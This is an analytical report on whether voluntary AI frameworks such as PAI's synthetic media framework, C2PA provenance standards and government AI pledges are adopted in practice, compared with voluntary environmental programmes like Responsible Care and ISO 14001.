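# What predicts whether non-binding industry AI frameworks are adopted

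## What counts as adopting a voluntary AI framework?

A non-binding, or voluntary, framework is a set of practices that organisations agree to follow without a legal duty to do so. AI developers and the social media platforms that carry AI-generated content have signed many of them. The practices range from labelling AI-generated videos to testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), much of global AI policy consists of large companies voluntarily following government recommendations. Whether companies are judged to have kept their promises depends partly on how one defines adoption.

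Meta's adoption of the main provenance standard is hard to classify. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes this standard for recording how people made and edited a piece of media, and with which tools. Files that follow it carry signed metadata called Content Credentials. Meta joined the coalition's steering committee in September 2024, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested several AI generators and found that images and videos from Meta's generator, meta.ai, did not seem to carry Content Credentials. The 2024 announcement described Meta reading credentials to label images on its platforms, but contained no promise to attach them to its own generator's output. Meta AI did mark its images, as the news industry standards body IPTC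 pointed out, but in an ordinary photo-metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. So one could fairly describe Meta that spring as a leader of the provenance effort, as a partial participant, or as a company whose images reached many viewers with no usable signal.

### Guidance, standards and pledges

Voluntary AI frameworks come in three kinds, and keeping the promise means something different in each.

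Guidance on practice consists of recommendations that each organisation interprets for itself. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners come from industry, the media, universities and civil society, launched *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* in February 2023 after taking feedback from more than 100 stakeholders. One recommendation is that toolmakers "make best efforts" to embed signals of AI origin in what their tools produce. Supporters agree to take part in a community of practice and to contribute one case example a year. PAI does not audit or certify them, and likens the document to "a constitution, not a set of laws". Ten organisations backed the launch, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, and *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* names eight that joined later. Because the wording is so open, two supporters can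 behave quite differently and both truthfully say they follow it.

A technical standard is specific enough for a tester to check whether a product meets it. Since late 2025, C2PA has run a conformance programme that publicly lists products once they meet its specification and a set of security requirements. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the programme covers tools that create or read credentials, and the certificate authorities whose certificates let a reader trust the signature. Companies can attach credentials without joining the programme, as early implementers did before it existed.

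Pledges to governments are public promises that companies make at a government's invitation. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, including on red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), the security of model weights and watermarking. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frontier safety protocols, which are rules for testing their most capable models and for responding when one reaches a danger threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 16 signatories at the summit, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 in all.

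Critics of these pledges tend to object that companies control the text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the companies define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the commitments on their own authority. This matters for measuring adoption because a company that can rewrite its commitments can always make them match what it does. The same paper rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions of governance, but this rating covers their design, not what the companies went on to do.

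Two European codes combine features of more than one kind of framework. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content as practical guidance, and companies sign it with the European Commission. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content whether or not they sign. Signatories may rely on the code to show that they comply, while companies that don't sign must show it by other means and may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). "Legal backing" here means that signing is voluntary but the underlying duty is mandatory. The EU's earlier code for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, supports compliance with the same Act.

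| Framework | Date | Who wrote it | Signatories | Verification | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI's synthetic media framework | February 2023 | PAI, with feedback from more than 100 stakeholders | 18 | None; supporters contribute case examples | None |
| C2PA standard | Coalition launched in 2021 | C2PA's members | More than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications, by C2PA's count | Optional conformance testing, with a public list of products | None of its own |
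| White House commitments | July 2023 | US officials and company executives | 16 | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Companies and the host governments | 16 at the summit, later 20 | None; companies publish their own protocols | None |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Independent experts | More than two dozen (December 2025) | The Commission supervises the underlying duties | AI Act |
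| EU code on AI-generated content | June 2026 | Independent experts | 266 (November 2026) | Market surveillance authorities check the underlying duties | AI Act, from August 2026 |

The two codes backed by a law are also the two most recent and the only two that independent experts wrote. If they turn out to have the best record, the law, the expert drafting and the date will all be possible explanations.

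### Four levels of adoption

An organisation can adopt a framework at four levels. It can sign the framework by publicly agreeing to it, publish a policy that sets out what it will do, and implement that policy in its products. It reaches the fourth level if the framework has its intended effect, such as a viewer learning that a photograph is synthetic or a developer holding back a dangerous model.

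Suppose a company called Pellucid sells an image generator. It supports PAI's guidance, has made a pledge to its government and sits on a standards committee. Its published policy is to attach provenance metadata to every image. The web version of the generator does this, but the phone app, built by a different team, does not. Customers make 1,000 images, 600 of them on the web, and post them all to two social networks. One network strips metadata from uploads, and 450 of the marked images go there. The other 150 go to a network that doesn't read the metadata field Pellucid uses, so no viewer sees an AI label on any image. Pellucid could truthfully call itself a committed supporter of provenance, but it would score full marks for signing and policy, 60% for implementation and zero for effect.

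Pellucid is to blame for the 400 images from the phone app, and the networks for the other 600. This kind of effect requires several companies to act together, so a zero at the last level doesn't mean that any one signatory failed. A company can also meet a later level without meeting the earlier ones. For example, a company that never signs the EU code on AI-generated content still has to mark its output, and may do it well.

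Some real signatories also reach one level but not the next. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight had not published the promised protocol by November 2025. Companies can also announce policies before putting them into practice. In December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a label. Harrison Dupré (2026), who reported this in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, treated effective enforcement as a separate question. Until someone measures enforcement, the announcement belongs at the second level.

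Each way of checking on companies covers only some of these levels. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories using the companies' own public documents, so their results describe policies and disclosures more directly than products. Conformance testing examines the product, but a pass is weak evidence of how often customers use the feature or whether the credential survives an upload. Indicator posted AI-made images to social networks and looked for labels, which comes closest to measuring effect. Even so, the presence of a label is only a proxy for what the frameworks aim to achieve, since a viewer may misread it. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company and both be correct.

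### What a count of signatories leaves out

The number of signatories is the easiest figure to find but the weakest evidence of adoption. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to its code on AI-generated content on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. OpenAI and the National Bank of Romania each count as one signatory, while seven offices of the advertising network McCann are listed separately. The section for companies that provide generative AI systems has 103 signatories and the section for organisations that use them has 219, so 56 must have signed both. The ten or so large developers on the list are a better guide than the total to how much of the world's synthetic media the code covers.

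C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. A live application could be a camera that signs every photograph or a trial on one web page, and the figure does not show how many are of each kind.

A signature may also cover a promise that does not apply to the signer. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 White House signatories full marks for watermarking and provenance, although only eight of the 16 made audio or image models. The EU code allows this by design, because suppliers of marking and detection tools may sign the section for providers even though the Act's marking duty does not bind them. Their signatures may well be useful, since they build the tools others need to comply, but signing is not evidence that they have accepted a constraint.

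In other cases, the promise describes what the signer was already doing. When Meta (2026) announced that it was signing the EU code, it traced its work on labelling back to February 2024 and said that the code aligned with that work. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work on C2PA and on its watermark, SynthID, in much the same way. Companies like to present new obligations as existing practice, and the code's details may still force both companies to change. But these statements provide little evidence that signing changed their conduct.

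The opposite error can occur when a company keeps a promise but leaves no public evidence. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories never promised to publish proof, and Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they did not find sufficient documentation. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. Some of those companies may protect their weights well and have sound reasons for not saying how, but an outsider cannot distinguish them from any that have no protections to describe.

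These gaps contribute to accusations of "ethics washing", which *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes as voluntary frameworks that bring reputational benefits without constraining behaviour. The accusation fits a company that signs a framework, gains credit for it and changes nothing, but it fits less well if the company changed nothing because it was already doing what the framework recommends.

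### Selection effects

That last possibility is the main obstacle to showing that any framework works. Members may behave better than outsiders because well-behaved firms chose to join, not because joining changed them. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

The White House scores do not show whether signing changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before scoring, so the two-month head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments. Their study cannot test this because it scored companies only once, at the end of 2024, and included only signatories. They recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did and clarify what they changed because of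 the commitments.

Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Companies with poor reputations have the most to gain from joining a respectable list, and if enough of them join, members will look worse than non-members even if the framework did some good.

To separate selection from a real effect, a researcher needs readings from before and after a firm joins, and the same readings from comparable firms that stayed out. Suppose that platforms in a framework label 60% of AI images and platforms outside it label 25%. The gap is 35 points. Now suppose that before the framework existed the figures were 40% and 10%. Members improved by 20 points and outsiders by 15, which leaves

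(60 − 40) − (25 − 10) = 5 points

for the framework to explain. Even those five points rest on an assumption, known as parallel trends: that without the framework both groups would have improved by the same amount. Laws make this awkward in AI. The text of the AI Act had been public for about two years when companies signed the code on AI-generated content, and a firm that prepared early would show its improvement in the "before" reading.

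Staggered joining dates make it easier to tell whether a framework changed its members' conduct. If firms join in different years and each one's conduct shifts soon after it joins, a single outside event, such as a new law, is unlikely to explain all the shifts. *Price Cap vs. Per-Unit Subsidies* (2026) makes a similar comparison in health care, tracking the same provider's prices before and after it switches subsidy programmes. Those programmes differ in substance only in their reimbursement formula, yet the paper does not claim to have eliminated the problem of selection. That problem is probably harder to deal with for AI frameworks, which differ from one another in nearly everything and have far fewer members.

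The timing of joining is not random either. TikTok moved up to C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) welcomed it by praising its "early and scaled implementation" of Content Credentials. TikTok had implemented the standard before it took the seat, so a researcher who treated the seat as the cause of implementation would have the order backwards.

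## Which voluntary programmes worked in other industries?

Voluntary AI frameworks are too few and too new to reveal much about why some change behaviour and others don't. Environmental programmes have a much longer record, and since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of the toxic chemicals that individual factories release. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members across thousands of factories and many years.

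Much of the attention has gone to two programmes that seem to have had opposite results. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code of conduct, did not reduce its members' pollution and may have increased it. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, seems to have helped its members obey the law. The usual explanation is that outside auditors checked the ISO members and nobody checked the chemical firms, but the programmes also differed in other ways.

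### Why weak companies join good clubs

The main theory of these programmes treats them as clubs. In economics, a club good is something that non-members can't use but that members can share without using it up, such as an uncrowded golf course. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) argue that the club good is a reputation. Customers, neighbours and regulators can't easily see how well a firm manages its pollution, so they rely on the programme's name. Fees are usually small, and members earn the use of that name mainly by doing what the programme requires.

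This arrangement gives firms a reason to join and then shirk. Suppose the programme's name is worth $150,000 a year to a member and following the rules costs $100,000. An honest member gains $50,000. A member that signs and does nothing gains the full $150,000 unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses the whole benefit. If the chance of exposure is p, shirking earns 150,000 × (1 − p) on average, so honesty pays better only if

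p > 100,000 / 150,000 = 2/3.

Complying is financially worthwhile only if the chance of being exposed for breaking the rules, p, exceeds the cost of complying divided by the value of the reputation. Cheaper rules lower this threshold, and so does a fine on top of the lost reputation. If members report on themselves and nobody checks, p is close to zero and even a cheap rule isn't worth following for the money alone.

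Economists distinguish two problems, either of which can leave a voluntary programme with members no better than outsiders. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join to hide among better ones. Moral hazard occurs when firms reduce their effort after joining because membership protects them from criticism.

Money may not be all that matters, though. Some sociologists argue that firms also respond to embarrassment in front of their peers, and that regular meetings spread new norms. Firms, especially small ones, may also break the rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them. Training might help those firms a lot, but audits would do little for them.

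Fewer firms will also accept stricter rules. For example, a strict programme with 10 members that each cut pollution by 30 tonnes would achieve a total cut of 300 tonnes, while a lax one with 100 members that each cut 5 tonnes would achieve 500. In a study of members alone, the strict programme would appear six times as effective, even though the lax one cut more pollution overall.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

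The chemical industry had a strong motive to regulate itself. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, finds that such codes arise in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

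The programme had over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. For example, it required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke membership but had never expelled a company for falling short.

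Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, had no sanctions, which made it a good test of whether peer pressure and shared expertise are enough. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each factory's emissions from its size and sector, and scored the factory by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

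Large firms, well-known firms and firms focused on chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Members were also dirtier than similar firms in the same branch, as the theory of adverse selection predicts, though King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between firms, such as an unusually dirty product. However, the estimate relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these, as the number of members in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The study is therefore better evidence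 that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

Responsible Care members improved no faster after the programme began than before. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, and fell faster once the programme began, but the acceleration came from firms outside it. The association could still have presented the industry-wide figures as a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the non-members.

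Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample, following 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They also used a different method to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They looked for instrumental variables, which here are factors that made a plant's owner more likely to join without directly affecting that plant's pollution.

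One source of variation in membership was regulatory pressure on the firm's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up a plant there, meeting the programme's requirements becomes cheaper for the company as a whole. Its Louisiana plant may then join for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method would fail if cleaner technology spread from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana plant, because New Jersey's pressure would then affect Louisiana's pollution directly, not just through membership.

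One study of a voluntary programme found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of typical progress. I would put less weight on the exact figure than on its direction, because an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution per employee, with increases of 7–9% in only some of its models. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

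The two research teams disagree about whether Responsible Care did harm, probably because they used different methods. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that the fixed-effects result was inconclusive because so few plants changed status and the yearly production figures were unreliable. All of this evidence concerns the programme's early form. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005.

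### ISO 14001: a code with auditors

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, requires a factory to review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibility and have a way of correcting problems. It doesn't set pollution targets. A firm may declare that it meets the standard, but certification requires an outside audit and another every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory.

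Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certification helped factories obey US air pollution law. Of the 3,709 factories in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each factory as out of compliance. A first model estimated which factories would get certified, using their size, emissions, inspections and record in 1995 and 1996. A second estimated the effect of certification after correcting for that choice.

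Certified factories spent an estimated seven or so percentage points less time out of compliance than they would have otherwise, or roughly 25 days a year. On a simple average, certified factories were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the correction for who joined, and its size depends on whether that correction is right. The result held up in several other versions of the model.

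The factories most likely to join ISO 14001 had been out of compliance about half the time. Those with perfect records and those that always broke the rules were less likely to join. The effect of joining was also somewhat smaller among factories with perfect records, as one would expect if they had less to improve.

*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, another study of thousands of US facilities, found instead that the standard attracted companies with superior environmental performance, and that they improved further after adopting it. The two studies may disagree about who joined because they measure different things, since a factory can pollute little for its size and still break rules about equipment and paperwork. They agree on the more important point, that certified facilities improved after joining.

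Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because outside audits stop members from shirking. Managers and regulators they interviewed said much the same, but Potoski and Prakash admit that they have no direct evidence of this. There are at least two other explanations. The studies measured different outcomes, and better management might reduce violations more easily than it reduces pollution. The two programmes also recruited differently. Chemical firms had to accept Responsible Care to belong to a trade association that also lobbied for them, whereas factories sought ISO certification for its own sake.

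Outside certification improves the odds that a voluntary programme works, but doesn't guarantee it. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviewed research on schemes that certify goods as sustainable and found 37 relevant studies, only 14 of which used methods likely to give credible results. Six of the 14 found environmental or social benefits.

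Public ratings, another kind of check, may work best on the worst performers. The 2013 review by Potoski and Prakash describes a project that rated pulp and paper mills in India. The largest and dirtiest mills improved significantly, but the cleanest did not. The review also cites research by Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash, which found that some trade-association programmes attract environmental leaders and others attract laggards. A programme full of laggards may compare badly with outsiders and still have the most room to do good.

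### Regulators in the background

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets and checks standards for US nuclear plants, is the most admired example of self-regulation, but it had a powerful regulator behind it. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessments of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

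It is hard to know how much credit the regulator deserves, because the nuclear industry also had few companies and regulation limited the competition between them, so members had less to gain from cutting corners. King and Lenox conclude from the contrast that a programme may need "informed outsiders" who can both see what members do and punish them. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports Andrew King's similar view that effective programmes use pressure from government or campaign groups, check members impartially and have forums for revising the rules.

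Regulators can also affect who joins. In the ISO study, factories that had received more inspections were more likely to seek certification. The EPA's 33/50 programme asked firms to cut releases of certain chemicals. The agency had promised participants no special treatment, but inspection rates afterwards fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms. Fewer inspections give firms a reason to join, but they also remove some of the checks on members' behaviour.

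The way a programme makes its rules may also affect whether people trust it and companies join. Outsiders will hesitate to trust a code if its sponsors can quietly weaken it after it has earned a good name, and companies will hesitate to join if the sponsors can tighten it once leaving is expensive. Some programmes limit their own freedom to change the rules. To approve a standard, ISO needs the support of two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting and three-quarters of all voting members. The US forestry industry gave 18 independent experts seats on a review board, and it strengthened its standards after attacks from campaign groups that had set up a rival scheme. The argument is plausible, but it has only one suggestive case behind it, and the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 did not test the effect of drafting separately.

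### When adoption depends on other adopters

Universal membership has a drawback for a reputational club, because membership then no longer identifies the leaders. Technical standards, by contrast, become more useful as more people use them, as languages do. For example, viewers learn little from a photograph signed under the C2PA provenance standard if the platform that shows it doesn't read the signature. The first adopters pay the full cost of adoption and get little of the benefit, so a good standard can fail because everyone is waiting for others to adopt it first.

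Do Not Track shows a second way to fail. It was a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user across the web. The major browsers had all added it by the end of 2012, since it cost them little. Websites that obeyed it could lose advertising revenue, and most ignored it. California passed a law in 2013 that required sites to disclose how they responded, but a site could lawfully disclose that it did nothing. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, tried to get advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates to agree on what the setting should mean, but closed its working group on the setting in 2019 without a finished standard.

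Global Privacy Control, which a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The difference is that California's privacy law already gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and the state's rules treat the signal as a valid request to stop those sales. In 2022 the state's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora over allegations that included failing to act on the signal.

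California's law gave websites a reason to comply with Global Privacy Control. It also defined what counted as a sale, whereas the consortium's members could not agree on what counted as tracking under Do Not Track. These two effects are difficult to separate. Global Privacy Control also asks for less than Do Not Track did, which may explain part of its greater success. The law does not make compliance universal, since it applies only to certain businesses and only for residents of California.

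### Predictions for voluntary AI frameworks

Evidence from other industries suggests six predictions. Those about verification and legal backing have the most support, and the one about drafting has the least.

1. Companies will keep their promises more often when they can't rewrite the text on their own. This predicts little about who signs, since firms may prefer a code that they control. Evidence that codes written by members alone do just as well would count against it.
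2. A framework that admits anyone and expels nobody will attract some weak performers, so its members may be no better than outsiders.
3. Outside checks will narrow the gap between what companies publish and what they do, especially if failure costs them something. The effect should be largest among middling and poor performers. If companies improve just as much when they only report on themselves, then peer pressure matters more than Responsible Care suggests.
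4. A law behind a framework will raise adoption if it defines the duty precisely and someone enforces it. A law that only requires disclosure will do less.
5. Companies will adopt the cheap parts of a framework first and may never reach the expensive ones. Publishing a policy should therefore be more common than giving up revenue or delaying a product. Where an expensive promise is kept without any check, the likeliest explanation is that the company had its own reasons to do it.
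6. Where a practice works only if other companies take part, adoption will stall at the points where one firm's work passes to another. Firms that control both ends, such as a company that owns an image generator and a social network, should move first. If they don't, the obstacle is probably cost or a lack of interest, and recruiting more members won't remove it.

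## What did the Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework change?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote its synthetic media framework with newsrooms and human rights groups as well as companies. The framework had no outside checks or penalties, and no law backed it. If careful drafting were enough to change what companies do, the effect should be visible here. The main evidence is a set of 18 case studies that the framework's supporters wrote about their own work. The clearest sign of influence is TikTok's rule on disclosing AI-generated videos, though it is doubtful that the framework led to that rule.

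### What supporters agreed to

The Partnership on AI (PAI) drafted the text between January 2022 and January 2023. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and PAI took public comments and consulted more than 50 organisations. According to *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI was the "primary arbiter" of the wording and deliberately limited policymakers' role.

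The companies therefore could not rewrite the framework on their own, but they helped fund PAI, which could. According to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), PAI's commercial partners make charitable donations to it, while non-profit partners pay nothing. Leibowicz, who headed PAI's work on AI and the media, acknowledges that its closeness to industry frustrates some people, but replies that most of its partners have always been civil society organisations.

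The framework has separate recommendations for builders, who make the tools; creators, who use them; and distributors, who publish the results or host what others post. It distinguishes direct disclosure, which the audience can notice, such as a label or spoken disclaimer, from indirect disclosure, which is embedded in the file, such as C2PA metadata. Under the framework, creators should explain how they obtained consent from the people they depict, with an exception for reasonable artistic or satirical work. Newsrooms should also make sure those people agreed to the material's distribution, not just its creation.

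Most of the framework is hard to breach. Builders should "take steps" to provide disclosure tools. Distributors should disclose other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it, so a platform that invests little in detection will have little to disclose.

PAI could not compel supporters to follow its recommendations, but it could require them to explain in a yearly case example how they had approached those recommendations. *From Principles to Practices* (Partnership on AI, 2024) describes this requirement as a remedy for the usual lack of accountability in voluntary frameworks.

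By August 2026 PAI's website listed one case study per supporter. PAI had published ten in March 2024, along with one of its own, and the other eight by June 2025. The ten launch partners had been supporters for more than three years, so one case a year from each would have come to about 30. The shortfall could be smaller than it looks, because supporters could also explore a case through a pilot, which may not have been made public. Even so, the yearly duty, which PAI thought it could enforce, seems to have lapsed after one round.

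### Who joined and who stayed out

Besides Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, the launch partners were the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, the human rights group WITNESS and three start-ups that generate synthetic voices or video: D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined by September 2023, when Truepic, which makes image authentication tools, announced that it was joining too (Truepic, 2023). Four research and civil society groups brought the total to 18 by November 2024, and it was unchanged in August 2026. The EU's later code on AI-generated content, which is backed by a law, had far more signatories within six months.

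Eleven of the framework's 18 supporters are companies, including several of the largest generators and platforms. Amazon and IBM helped found PAI and Apple joined it in 2017, but none of the three supports the framework. Midjourney and Stability AI, which make popular image generators, are also missing from the list, as is the social network X.

Many of the companies that joined were already committed to the subject. Adobe had started the Content Authenticity Initiative, a campaign to show where media comes from, in 2019, and the initiative had over 900 members by the time PAI launched its framework. Respeecher, which clones voices, said in its launch statement, published in PAI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, that it had worked on controlling the technology since its founding. PAI seems to have attracted companies that were already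 committed, the opposite of the selection in Responsible Care, so its members would look good whether or not the framework had any effect.

### Practices that came first

The BBC's case study is about *I'm An Alcoholic: Inside Recovery*, a documentary it broadcast nearly three months before the framework's launch. It aired on 7 December 2022, according to that day's report in the trade magazine Broadcast. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous do not reveal their identities outside meetings, so the producers replaced the interviewees' faces with synthetic ones. A narrator explained this at the start, and a caption repeated it whenever an altered face appeared.

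In Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the BBC called the film "a meaningful implementation of the Framework". But the BBC had helped draft the framework, so its staff may have known what was coming, and it wrote that the principles matched its existing editorial policy and instincts. Disclosure added nothing to the cost of the film, so the case doesn't show what the BBC would do if disclosure were expensive. The BBC's more modest claim that the framework became a reference point for internal discussions is easier to believe.

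Synthesia, a London company whose customers turn scripts into videos with AI presenters, wrote a case study about checking content before it makes a video. Most platforms act only after someone has posted something harmful. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) dates this approach to 2017, six years before the framework. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, the framework gave the company a "frame of reference" for its own principles of consent, control and collaboration. The case study may still be useful to others because it describes hard decisions about videos on sexual health and cryptocurrency.

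### A practice the framework may have shaped

The timing of TikTok's new rules suggests that the framework could have influenced them. On 21 March 2023, three weeks after the framework's launch, Pretoria News' *TikTok bans some deepfakes amid moderation changes* (2023) reported that users would have to disclose realistic synthetic scenes, for instance with a sticker or caption. TikTok also introduced a switch for creators to mark such posts. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the framework gave TikTok examples of harmful uses, and TikTok responded to its recommendations on disclosure.

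Three weeks is probably too short to write and approve a worldwide policy, so if the framework influenced TikTok, it more likely did so during the year of drafting. TikTok's plans could also have influenced PAI's text. TikTok also had its own reasons to act, as AI-generated videos were becoming common on its platform.

In May 2024 TikTok (2024) announced that it would use attached Content Credentials to automatically label AI-generated content uploaded from certain other platforms. PAI had recommended this kind of disclosure, but the change owed more to C2PA's technical standard, which made the automatic labels possible.

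### Decisions the framework left alone

CBC News faced nearly the same choice as the BBC and made the opposite decision. One of its local teams was reporting on online romance fraud, and a victim who had lost tens of thousands of dollars would speak only if CBC concealed his identity. The producers found software that could turn him into a virtual person with a different face and voice but the same emotions.

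CBC's standards office refused. It did not know how the software company would use the footage, and the invented face might resemble a real person. It also worried that viewers would form impressions of a personality that did not exist, even if a label told them the face was synthetic. CBC wrote in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024) that its own standards were "more constraining than the Framework" and that the decision had been quick and easy. Both the BBC's film and CBC's refusal are compatible with the framework, so knowing that a broadcaster supports it would not have helped predict either decision.

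OpenAI's case study, misleadingly titled *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (Partnership on AI, 2024), describes three ways the company considered to identify pictures made with its DALL·E image generator. Metadata was cheap, but anyone could remove it by taking a screenshot. OpenAI thought determined users could evade watermarks fairly easily too. It chose a classifier, a program that estimates whether an image came from DALL·E 3. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression.

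A classifier embeds no signal in an image, and only people OpenAI gives access to can use it. PAI's "best efforts" wording on embedded signals is loose enough that OpenAI could argue it had complied. OpenAI held back out of a serious concern that weak signals in images would create false confidence. Its classifier for AI-written text, released in January 2023, had raised the same concern. OpenAI withdrew that tool in July because it was inaccurate and people might rely on it for important decisions.

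OpenAI complained that PAI's framework did not help with this trade-off or with deciding who should have access to the classifier. Among its motives, it cited its pledge to the White House and a wish to at least match other companies' commitments. By the time PAI published the case study in March 2024, OpenAI had begun attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E images after all, but the case study was written before that change and does not explain it.

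In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI", and many creators were surprised to find the label on pictures they had only lightly edited. Pressure from users led Meta to change the wording to "AI info", as Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* recounts.

### Problems with the case studies

The supporters chose their own topics and wrote about themselves, and PAI had said from the start that it would not audit anyone. Its questionnaire also encouraged favourable answers, because organisations had to identify which of the framework's principles they had used and what opportunities the framework had created for them. PAI did not ask what they would have done without it. The BBC could therefore answer the questions using an earlier film without misleading anyone.

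In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), Partnership on AI (PAI) mostly describes the framework's effects as improvements in understanding. A newsroom "better grasped" how to fit AI risks into its standards, and a human rights group could explain more clearly how artists should get consent. The main claim about a product is that a dating app became better at authenticating its users' profiles. PAI acknowledges that its conclusions come from a "limited sample".

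Leibowicz interviewed 23 people, 13 from organisations that had taken part in PAI's projects and ten policymakers. Several others declined because of employer restrictions. She had worked on the projects herself and was studying how such groups understand the problem and collaborate. Her interviews are therefore a poor test of whether anyone's product changed.

### What the framework did achieve

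The reporting duty led companies to publish information they rarely volunteer, such as why OpenAI distrusted metadata and why CBC turned down a technology that its own producers wanted. The White House signatories, by contrast, left outsiders unsure whether they had kept some of their promises. PAI also acknowledged that companies often promote voluntary governance to hold off regulation, and that voluntary commitments alone would not guarantee that firms document their hard decisions.

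In the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Leibowicz said that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework when developing their policies. She also said that PAI had "greatly shaped" the work of a US government group on synthetic content, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the UN and the OECD had used its guidance. Leibowicz ran the programme, and her interviewer worked for an initiative that Adobe founded. The interview gives no example of a passage that a regulator borrowed.

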